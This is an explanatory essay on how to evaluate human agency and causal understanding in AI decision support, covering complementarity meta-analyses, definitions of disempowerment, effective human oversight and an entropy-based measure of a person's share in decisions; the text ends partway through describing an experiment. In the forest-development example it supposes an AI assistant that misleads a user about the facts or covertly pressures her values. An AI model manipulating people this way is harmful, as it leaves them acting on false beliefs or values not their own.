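# Measuring whether people who use AI decision support stay in control and understand cause and effect

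## Decision support, user studies and the limits of accuracy

An AI decision-support system gives a person a prediction, recommendation or explanation and leaves the decision to them. Doctors use such systems to read scans, judges to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and banks to decide who gets credit. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, reviewed more than 100 papers reporting user studies of such systems and found that the most common measure of people's decisions was accuracy, the share of cases they got right.

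Accuracy does not measure whether the person still controls the decision, which researchers call agency. It also does not measure whether the person comes away with true beliefs about cause and effect.

For example, a loan officer receives an application that lists the applicant's income, their credit history and the purpose of the loan. A model trained on past loans estimates the chance of default (failure to repay) at, say, 30% and recommends refusal. The officer looks at the file and the prediction, then approves or refuses the loan. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a version in which the officer has the final say, can consider circumstances such as a recent job change, and can pause the system if they find systematic bias.

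Some lenders work this way. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. According to their slides on the same work, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the company's staff decided alone from 2016 to 2020 and its AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have seen the AI's recommendation when making decisions. The company brought people back partly to reach clients for whom "soft information" (roughly, what an officer learns that isn't recorded in a database) might matter more. Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information.

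The loan officer and the model work from different evidence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk prediction in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the machine's prediction as $f(X)$ and the human's as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. Both predictions use the recorded facts $X$, but only the human's also depends on unrecorded facts $U$ and on noise $\varepsilon$, such as the effect of tiredness or of a noticeable cue that means little. For the loan officer, $U$ might be the new job and $\varepsilon$ the effect of a firm handshake.

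### How a user study works

The basic study compares three arms on the same cases: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The cases come from old records, so the researchers already know the right answers. The AI-alone arm only requires running the model. The researchers randomly assign people to the other two arms, so that the groups differ in skill or diligence only by chance, and a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the system. If participants chose their own arm, the most diligent might all pick the AI, and the researchers could mistake the effect of their diligence for a benefit of the AI.

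Many studies use a variant in which each person decides twice. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants played loan officers on cases from a dataset of 255,347 loans. For each case, they rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the system's prediction of repayment, and could then revise their rating. If the loan defaulted, a participant lost ten cents for giving it the top rating and gained ten cents for giving it the bottom rating. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses the same two steps, with eleven facts about each application.

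Having people decide both before and after seeing the advice shows how it changed each person's answer, which comparing separate groups cannot show. But Lai and colleagues point out that people who must first commit to an answer engage more deliberately with the decision. A bank that shows the prediction from the start should not expect the same behaviour.

These studies yield three kinds of data. Behavioural data cover the decisions people made, how they revised them and how long they took. In self-reports, people say, for example, how far they trust the system or how well they think they understand it. Knowledge tests have right answers, and in a common one people predict the model's output on new cases.

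### Beating both the person and the machine

Task performance is how good the decisions are by an outside standard, such as accuracy, speed or cost. Accuracy is easy to compute but can be misread. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Likewise, a loan officer who approves every applicant has high accuracy in a year when few borrowers default. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although a bad loan may cost the bank far more than turning away a good borrower.

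Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are often confused: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and what happens to people's decisions when they receive its advice. Answering one doesn't settle the others. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) addresses the second question with an experiment in car lending, where algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Jansen and colleagues' 2020 working paper reports a sample of 140,000 randomly assigned applications. This is strong evidence on how the algorithm compares with human underwriters, but it doesn't show how well underwriters would do with the algorithm's advice.

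On the third question the result depends heavily on the baseline. If people with the AI beat people alone, researchers speak of human augmentation. If they beat both people alone and the AI alone, researchers speak of complementarity, or synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by error: complementarity holds on a set of cases when

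$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

where $L$ is the average error of each.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect ($g = 0.64$, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, giving the task to the better of the two would have worked better than combining them, at least on the outcomes these experiments measured.

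The average combines two opposite results: when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experimental design run on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone got 73% right, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again got 73%, but people alone got 81% and the combination 90%. They guess that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the pooled results don't test it.

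Most of those systems predate the spread of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026, with almost entirely new studies. Again, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experimenters measured the AI alone. The first may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, as they had in 2024. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries could be wrong.

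Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, looked at the mechanism. Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Then only disagreements matter, and for yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is short:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{team}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{AI}} = P(\text{person rightly overrules AI}) - P(\text{person wrongly overrules AI})$$

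The team beats the AI only if overruling rescues more cases than it spoils. By the same reasoning, it beats the person only if giving way to the AI fixes more errors than it introduces. Campagner and colleagues applied this framework to seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians decided first, saw the AI's answer, and then decided again. The accuracies were:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
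|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| ECG reading | 59% | 70% | 66% |

Synergy appeared in the first three datasets, the same three where clinicians alone outperformed the AI, though only by a point for the X-rays. In the other four, clinicians improved with the AI's help but still performed worse than the AI alone. This fits the 2024 split, but there are only seven datasets, and five of them used a simulated AI.

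Complementarity is the most demanding of the usual performance standards, but it requires little beyond relative accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues observe that two poor decision-makers can achieve it by performing less badly together. It can hold for a whole set of cases but fail for a subgroup. It doesn't account for the size of the gain or the effort involved. Nobody can compute it until the true outcomes are known, so an officer working on an open case can't use it to decide whether to follow the advice.

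### Measuring the thing you name

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A bathroom scale has construct validity as a measure of weight but not of health, even though the two are related.

User studies often have trouble measuring trust and understanding. Lai and colleagues found that some experimenters measured trust by questionnaire and others by how often people accepted the AI's suggestions. Acceptance is a behaviour that may not reflect a person's attitude. A loan officer rushing to clear forty files may accept every recommendation from a model she distrusts. Measures of understanding have a similar problem, because people who say they understand a model often cannot predict what it will do.

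Accuracy is a fair measure of task performance, with the exceptions already given. It is not a measure of control or understanding, because a person can decide well without being in charge of the decision or knowing why it is right.

### Correlation, cause and what would have happened

Two things correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. A model that predicts loan defaults needs only correlations. For example, if a bank's records show that borrowers who recently changed their phone number default more often, the model can use that to predict well, even though changing a phone number doesn't cause anyone to default.

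One thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, or at least its probability. A factor can be correlated with an outcome without causing it in several ways, two of which matter most here. First, both may have a common cause. People who lose their jobs may switch to a cheaper phone contract with a new number and also stop repaying their loans, so new numbers and defaults are correlated although neither causes the other. Second, an effect may be mistaken for a cause. The bank's collections desk calls borrowers because they have already fallen behind, so those who receive many calls default more often, and a loan officer could wrongly conclude that the calls cause the defaults.

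An intervention tests whether one thing causes another by setting the supposed cause from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes this from observation. $P(\text{default} \mid \text{new number})$ is the default rate among people who have a new number, and $P(\text{default} \mid do(\text{new number}))$ is the rate if someone gave people new numbers regardless of their circumstances. In the example, the first is high and the second is no higher than usual. Random assignment in a user study is an intervention, and so is encouraging loan officers to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that when researchers did this in a field experiment, the officers decided more accurately and more fairly.

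In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone. This does not establish that explanations help, because no one assigned them at random across those experiments. Teams that build in explanations might also pick tasks at which the AI is strong, which would produce the larger gains by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues say that such comparisons do not establish causes. Their 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations.

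A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a settled case, such as a loan application, if the officer had decided otherwise. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so lending data show repayment or default only for loans that were made. A study that uses these data tests officers only on applicants who had already passed one screening. Outside the laboratory, even measuring accuracy depends on outcomes that no one observed.

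### Two officers with the same score

Two hypothetical officers assess the same 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them. The first accepts every recommendation, so he must get 80 right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) sets out how a person's accuracy converges on the AI's as the share of advice they follow approaches 100%. The second officer reads each file, rings a few employers and overrules the model 12 times. She corrects the model's mistake in six of those cases but replaces a right answer with a wrong one in the other six, so she also gets 80 right.

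Accuracy does not distinguish these two officers. If the model improved, the first officer's score would rise even if he did nothing differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns about this case, in which people perform well with an accurate system while merely complying with it. Counting how often each officer overrules the model would distinguish them here, but it would fail if the second officer weighed all 100 files just as carefully and found the model's recommendation sound each time, because the two records would then be identical.

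## What agency means, and what it does not

An officer who accepts every AI recommendation can leave the same records as one who considers each file before deciding. They differ in agency, which has to be defined before it can be measured. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use technology, have written about agency for decades, mostly without defining it.

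### How researchers use the word

Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers published between 1990 and 2022. They searched the main human-computer interaction conference and five journals for "agency" and "autonomy" in abstracts and keywords, which gave 207 papers, and removed 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy. They developed their categories by closely reading 77 papers. One author classified all 161, and another independently classified 13 as a check, so the counts largely reflect one person's reading.

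Only 58 papers, about a third, explicitly defined agency or autonomy, and some of those definitions were circular. One described autonomy in a game as "a sense of freedom and autonomy to play the game as desired". In 47 papers, readers could infer the meaning from passing remarks, and in another 55 it was unclear or inconsistent. For example, a paper on a two-player game linked agency to making decisions rather than carrying out orders, then reported that the players who gave the orders wanted more agency, such as getting to shoot the monsters.

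Bennett and colleagues found that the papers differed in four aspects, usually without their authors pointing it out. A paper could fall into several categories.

| Aspect | What papers meant by agency or autonomy (number of papers) |
|---|---|
| Self-causation and identity | Carrying out an action (122); making the decision (99); getting a result that fits one's values (41); shaping one's own values and identity (24) |
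| Experience and material fact | Feeling in control (79); having real influence or means (113) |
| Time-scale | A few seconds or less (13); up to a few hours (113); days or longer (77) |
| Independence and interdependence | Acting without others (50); relying on others or acting with them (54) |

Acting, deciding and getting a result one values do not always occur together. A loan officer who clicks "refuse" because the bank requires her to follow the model's recommendation carries out the action without making the decision. If she thinks the refusal is right, she also gets a result she values, although she had no part in choosing it.

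People can also feel more in control than they are. In two of the papers, researchers used electrical stimulation to make people's muscles respond to an event before they could respond themselves. Delaying the stimulation slightly made people feel more agency, even though it still came before their own response. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) distinguishes material autonomy, which is real authority to decide plus the practical capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, which is the sense of being free. Bennett and colleagues worry that organisations could exploit the gap between the two. In one workplace study they reviewed, workers could schedule their own tasks and make their own decisions, but this came with stress, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks.

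Only 33 of the 161 papers discussed both the experience and the material fact. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that researchers also rarely connected different measures of the experience. They measured autonomy with questionnaires and the sense of agency with methods from neuroscience.

People sometimes give up control now to gain it later. Someone who blocks distracting websites has fewer choices this afternoon but may have more control over what they achieve this year. A one-hour experiment could record the loss and miss the later gain. It could also miss a loss of control that appears only later. None of the reviewed papers compared outcomes such as well-being before and after a session, or tracked them over the long term.

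Glawe and colleagues point out that autonomy doesn't require independence. An employer who makes clear demands can still support an employee's autonomy if the employee trusts the employer and the two share the same goals. If that is right, a person can take a lot of advice without losing agency.

Bennett and colleagues ask researchers to state which of these meanings they intend, rather than choosing one themselves. This is reasonable for a field that ranges from video games to dementia care, but an evaluation of decision support needs a more specific definition.

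### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a definition that is specific enough to apply to single cases. They developed it to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They define the loss of empowerment, so the definition runs in the negative. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that:

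1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. their value judgements are inauthentic, meaning untrue to their own values;
3. their actions are out of line with their values.

Values here are lasting principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences. All three conditions are matters of degree, and an AI conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person towards any of them.

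Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. It might instead leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override the environment. Or she might understand the facts and value the forest, but ask the AI to draft her public comment because she is short of time, and the draft might fail to express her position.

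The scrubland version shows why true belief is part of control. The woman chooses freely and acts on values that are really hers, but she wants to protect forests and her choice helps to clear one. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) also counts understanding the facts as part of decision-making, alongside being able to express a choice, appreciating its significance and reasoning consistently.

Agency is hard to evaluate because someone has to know what is true and what the person values, not just whether the person feels in charge. Sharma and colleagues could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the person rather than whether it had done so.

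The definition also doesn't specify which beliefs have to be accurate. The sensible reading is that only beliefs that bear on the decision matter, since a loan officer doesn't lose control over her loans by being wrong about the age of her office building.

### Trusting a doctor

A patient who needs an operation tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best, though she can't check his reasoning. Has she lost her agency?

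Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not disempowering in itself, and they use doctors and patients to distinguish potential from actual disempowerment. The potential exists because a doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what patients understand about their own health. Patients are actually disempowered when the doctor does not act in what they consider their best interest. For example, two patients may defer to their doctors in the same way, but only one is disempowered because her doctor never mentions a treatment she would have preferred.

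The patient's deference can count as her own choice even if she doesn't understand surgery, but she needs a roughly accurate idea of what she is handing over and to whom, and she must be able to take it back.

The same goes for the loan officer who accepts every recommendation. He may have compared the model's record with his own, found that the model does better and made a defensible decision to follow it, or he may have stopped reading the files. His acceptance rate is 100% either way. His case differs from the patient's in that the bank may employ him to catch what the model misses. If so, his deference could be voluntary and still leave the bank without the check it is paying for.

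### Acting efficiently for someone else's reasons

In the forest example, an AI might pressure a man into putting economic needs first. He might then write a persuasive letter, organise his neighbours and get the project approved. He would do very well on any test of effectiveness.

Some definitions of agency would have trouble excluding him. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) defines human agency as the capacity to act intentionally and reflectively, to make choices and to influence outcomes. The man acts intentionally, makes choices and certainly influences the outcome. Only the word "reflectively" might rule him out. Sharma and colleagues do rule him out, because his judgement isn't authentic. (They use "agency" more narrowly, for acting effectively, and argue that agency without authenticity isn't empowerment.)

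Manipulation is hard to tell from ordinary persuasion. His neighbour might hear good arguments about the local housing shortage, think them over and also come to support the project. Both people have changed their behaviour, but Sharma and colleagues are clear that this is not disempowering by itself. The test is whether the person's beliefs are now more or less accurate and whether their actions fit their values better or worse. That is the right test, but an observer who sees only the two letters of support can't apply it. Regret can be a clue, but a thoroughly manipulated person may never feel any.

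### Losing a skill

Sharma and colleagues also separate disempowerment from deskilling. They don't count it as disempowerment when someone relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. On their account, losing a skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value or to act on their values.

If the loan officer can no longer assess a file without the model, she has lost the ability that would let her notice its mistakes. As long as the model is right, her beliefs about applicants are accurate and her decisions turn out as she would want, so by the three-part definition nothing has gone wrong yet. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez would see a problem sooner, because in *Autonomy by Design* they treat skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in one's own field, as one of two components of autonomy in that field. The other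 is the capacity to form authentic values.

Their account seems better for professional decisions. A bank employs a loan officer partly to handle cases where the model fails, and she must already have the skill when they arise. Whether people actually lose such skills is a separate, empirical question.

### A veto and no time to use it

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) describes a computer tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable people were and help decide what support they received. After a computer-based interview, the tool placed each unemployed person in one of three categories. A clerk could accept or refuse the result.

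The clerks had the final say on paper, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which they overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases. The rate alone proves little, since clerks would also have few reasons to override a good tool. Their reasons for rarely overriding it are better evidence. Mostly they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

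The three-part definition handles these clerks badly. Suppose a clerk approves a profile that he would have refused if he had had time to read the file. He is disempowered because his action conflicts with his values. Now suppose he approves the next profile in the same way, but it happens to be one he would have chosen. His beliefs, values and action all meet the definition's conditions, so he is not disempowered, yet he had no more say than before. Sharma and colleagues accept this kind of result, writing that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. It even covers actions taken on a person's behalf. If the ministry replaced the clerk with a machine that always did what he would have wanted, the definition would not count him as disempowered.

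What is missing is control, and research on human oversight of AI supplies it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can influence the system in the ways that matter.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation.
- **Self-control:** they can act autonomously and keep their attention on the task.
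- **Fitting intentions:** they intend to do what the role requires.

The refusal button gave the Polish clerks some causal power, but they lacked epistemic access because they didn't have time to find out which profiles were wrong. Fear of supervisors is harder to classify, but it plausibly weakened both their self-control and their intention to correct mistakes. According to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), people in practice need enough time, knowledge and skill to intervene, and controls they can reach. Giving people real control therefore takes staff hours as well as a statement of formal authority.

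A workable definition of agency adds control to the three-part definition. A person has agency in a decision when they actually control it, act on true beliefs and act for their own reasons. The rushed clerk lacks control, the woman who thinks the forest is scrubland acts on a false belief, and the manipulated campaigner acts for reasons that aren't his own.

This meaning also connects agency to understanding cause and effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including the possible interventions and their consequences. Knowing the consequences of an intervention is causal knowledge. A bank manager who wrongly believes that collection calls cause defaults might stop the calls to reduce defaults and end up with more. She has little control over defaults despite her full authority over the calls.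 Causal knowledge isn't enough for agency either, since a clerk might know exactly why a profile is wrong but not dare to reject it.

Lack of choice may also affect how people see their own knowledge. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured feelings, so it doesn't show that the participants actually knew less. According to the paper, limited knowledge and causal contribution may matter less if the human is there mainly to improve performance. An organisation that wants only accuracy can reasonably decide not to support agency, but it shouldn't then claim that a human is in control.

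### Whose agency?

The loan officer uses the system to decide about the applicant, who is affected by the result and is called the decision subject. The unemployed people whom the Polish tool sorted were also decision subjects.

Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* describes how AI risk assessment in criminal courts can affect judges and defendants differently. Judges may feel pressure to conform to the AI's assessment, which limits their freedom to decide. Defendants face a different problem because the assessment is based on how other people with similar profiles behaved. Relieving the pressure on judges would not by itself give defendants a way to challenge that comparison.

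Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on the wrong person. It examines whether a judge, physician, caseworker or recruiter exercises sound judgement with the AI's help. Ji thinks it should also examine whether the person subject to that judgement has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape the decision.

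Ji supports this by discussing selected papers, not by counting them, but the design of the standard user study also supports it. When participants play loan officers, the applicants are rows in an old dataset. Such a study can measure only the officer's agency, because the participant's decision never reaches the applicants, who therefore can't be asked whether they understood a refusal or could contest it.

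Earlier guidance also reflects concern for decision subjects. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, includes the autonomy of both users and affected persons. In the 2022 assurance pattern, developers are expected to argue that a system places no undue constraint on any group whose autonomy is at risk. But both are meant for people who build or check systems, so they don't show that experimenters measure what happens to decision subjects.

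Ji also acknowledges research on recourse, a person's ability to get an unfavourable decision reversed. For example, a loan applicant might learn that the model would have recommended approval if her income had been slightly higher. Ji objects that recourse usually starts after someone else has fixed the goal. The applicant learns how to qualify for the loan but gets no help deciding whether it was worth wanting. This is a fair point about choosing a career or university, but it has less force for someone who has already decided that she needs the money. A realistic way to reverse the refusal would give her more control.

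The three-part definition doesn't fill this gap. An applicant may know exactly why the bank refused her, remain true to her values and respond as well as anyone could. She is not disempowered under this definition, even though the bank made the whole decision. Sharma and colleagues intend this. They ask whether someone is empowered within their situation and its constraints, and say that even a prisoner can be.

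The interests of users and decision subjects can also conflict. A loan officer who is free to overrule the model can help an applicant who has just started a new job, or refuse one she dislikes. A right of appeal gives applicants more control and officers less. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, the same person uses the system, makes the decision and lives with much of the result. A definition of agency written for such conversations has to be extended for banks and courts, where evaluators must measure the applicant's or defendant's control separately from the professional's.

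## How much of the decision comes from the person

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a single number for how much a professional contributes to a decision. Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, demonstrated it on autonomous weapons. Governments had promised to keep a human in the loop, but an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on would satisfy that promise without contributing anything to the decision.

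The number is called the human's causal responsibility. "Unique human contribution" is a more accurate name, because the formula gives the share of the variation in decisions that the system's output doesn't account for.

### From entropy to a share

Entropy is a measure of how hard something is to predict, in bits. Let $X$ now stand for the loan officer's choice, to approve or refuse. If $p(x)$ is the proportion of files on which she makes choice $x$, the entropy of her choices is

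$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If an officer approves half of all applications, her decisions have an entropy of 1 bit, like flips of a fair coin. If she approves 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing "approve" is usually right, and if she approves all of them, it is 0.

Let $Y$ be the AI's recommendation. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is how hard her choice is to predict for someone who already knows the recommendation. To compute it, take the entropy of her choices among the files the AI recommends approving, do the same for those it recommends refusing, and average the two figures, weighted by the number of files in each group. The unique human contribution is then

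$$\frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Suppose the AI recommends approval for 50 of 100 files, and the officer follows 90% of its recommendations of either kind. She approves 45 of the first 50 files and 5 of the others, which makes 50 approvals, so $H(X) = 1$. Within each group she goes one way 90% of the time, so

$$H(X \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

and her share is about 0.47. Other rates of following the AI give these shares:

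| Recommendations followed | Unique human contribution |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0 |

The scale is far from linear. An officer who overrules one recommendation in ten gets a share of nearly half, so 0.47 doesn't mean that the officer made 47% of the decisions.

The numerator can also be computed as $H(X \mid Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y)$, where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair of answers. In the example this is $1.47 - 1$. The preprint of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints the formula in its first equation as $H(X,Y) - H(X)$. This makes no difference in the example, where $H(X)$ and $H(Y)$ are both 1 bit, but it can matter in other cases. If an officer approves everything the AI recommends and half of the rest, the correct share is 0.62, but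 the misprinted formula gives 0.85.

With one recommendation and one choice, the share is one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of how strongly two variables are associated. For more complicated systems, Douer and Meyer condition on everything the machine contributes, including the data it gathers, its analysis and its recommendation. The share is undefined for an officer who makes the same choice on every file, because both entropies in the formula are then 0.

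### The coin-tosser, the contrarian and the careful officer

An officer who ignores both the file and the AI and tosses a coin gets a share of 1, the maximum, which Douer and Meyer interpret as full human responsibility, even though the officer's judgement played no part in the decision. Their model excludes this case by assuming that there is no internal noise, so whatever the system leaves unexplained must come from what the person saw and thought. But tiredness or a firm handshake can also affect a real officer's decision.

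A less extreme case of deciding at random is more worrying because it is harder to spot. Suppose an officer rolls a ten-sided die for each file and overrules the AI whenever he gets a one. He scores 0.47, the same as a colleague who overrules as many recommendations for good reasons.

The contrarian always does the opposite of what the AI recommends. The recommendation perfectly predicts his choice, so his share of the decision is 0. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) says a score of 0 means that the same outcomes would have occurred without the human. This is wrong for the contrarian, because removing him would reverse every decision.

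The careful officer reads each file, decides before looking at the recommendation, and finds each time that the AI agrees. She also scores 0, like someone who never opened a file. This is the most serious problem with using the share to measure control, because she would have made the same decisions without the system.

The problem also arises when the person and the AI agree only most of the time. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and an officer and an AI each judge 90% of applicants correctly, with unrelated errors. Even if the officer never sees the AI's output, the two will agree on 82% of applicants. Her share comes to 0.68, as if the AI accounted for about a third of the variation in her decisions, although it had no effect on them. The more accurate the two become, the more they agree and the lower her share falls.

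The share measures association, or how well the system's output predicts the person's choices. A low value can mean that the AI influenced the person, or only that the person's choices and the AI's output were based on the same facts.

### What to add to the share

One alternative is to ask whether the person could have changed the outcome. Douer and Meyer discuss an earlier measure that does this by defining a person's responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make their action decisive. They reject it for system design because it covers only one known set of actions and leaves out probability. It also wouldn't distinguish between the officers. Each of them has the final say, so $N = 0$ and they all score 1, including the one who never opens a file. The score measures their authority to decide, which the Polish job-centre clerks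 also had.

A better fix is to credit the person only with what can be traced to them. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) does this for text. It measures how improbable a text is for the language model that produced it, then calculates what proportion of that improbability disappears when the model is given the person's input. Someone who supplies a whole poem for polishing gets more credit than someone who supplies a title. The person gets no credit for random variation in the model's wording, whereas Douer and Meyer's formula attributes everything the AI leaves unexplained to the person.

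The same idea can be carried over to loans. Let $R$ be the officer's evidence beyond the AI's recommendation, such as what an employer told her on the phone. The part of her share that this evidence explains is

$$\frac{H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Y, R)}{H(X)}$$

This comes to the full 0.47 if she overrules the AI exactly when the employer contradicts the file, and to 0 for the officer with the die. Someone has to record $R$ before the decision, because otherwise he could roll the die and write down a reason afterwards. A prejudice can explain decisions just as well as a phone call can, so an evaluator still has to judge which reasons are acceptable.

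This doesn't help assess the careful officer, because she leaves no variation to explain. To assess her, an evaluator needs to know what she thought before she saw the advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people give an independent judgement before the recommendation appears, and asking for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with it. Comparing her answers from before and after the advice, as in the studies where people decide twice, shows whether it changed her answer.

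Even with these additions, the result measures only the control part of agency. An officer might refuse every applicant who has received many collection calls because he believes that the calls cause defaults. His decisions follow from evidence and differ from the AI's, so he could have a large share of the decision while acting on a false belief. The formulas also don't show whether his reasons are his own or somebody manipulated him into adopting them. Evaluators have to test beliefs and values separately from control.

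### Why a better system leaves less for the person

Douer and Meyer predict the share using signal detection theory, which describes how well a judge can tell two kinds of thing apart. Suppose bad borrowers look worse on paper than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap a lot. The judge's sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. With a cutoff midway between the averages, a judge with $d' = 1$ sorts 69% of cases correctly and one with $d' = 2.3$ sorts 87%.

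The model assumes a rational person who knows how good the system is and has evidence of their own. This person sets a cutoff for how bad a file must look before they refuse the loan, and moves it when the system gives its answer. They refuse a mildly worrying file after a warning, but after an all-clear they refuse only if the file looks terrible. The better the system is, the further apart these two cutoffs are, until hardly any file could lead the person to disagree with it.

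In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, the human share drops below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and it is close to zero once the system is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 60–80% if both are poor judges and 40–60% if both are good. Good judges agree more often, so some of that difference would appear even if the system had no influence on the person.

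A person who makes good use of a much better system will therefore contribute only a small share of the decision. If a bank required a large share from an officer working with such a system, the officer's decisions would be worse. Task performance and unique contribution conflict here, and I don't see how a better formula could change that. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the human may have full authority but almost no effect on the pattern of outcomes.

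Their prediction changes when the person and the system's designers have different priorities. If the designers care far more about avoiding bad loans than the loan officer does, the AI will recommend refusing loans she has good reason to approve. With a system three times as sensitive as the person, the predicted human share rises from under 10% to 40–50% when the person's and the system's cutoffs reflect very different priorities.

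The model also leaves out time, so it gives the person the same share of the decision whether a system waits for approval or proceeds unless someone stops it. This omission is serious for people like the Polish clerks, whose main constraint was time.

### Two experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer then tested how well the model predicts what people do. In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality-control inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it was an intact item, which tended to be short, or a defective one, which tended to be long. A red or green square showed how an automatic classifier had labeled the item. Students gained one point for a right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

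The experimenters set students' ability by changing how much the two groups of rectangles overlapped. They randomly assigned half the students to a hard version ($d' = 1$) and half to an easier one ($d' = 2.3$). Every student did 100 trials with a weak classifier ($d' = 1$) and 100 with a strong one ($d' = 2.3$). The first 50 trials with each classifier were mainly for learning.

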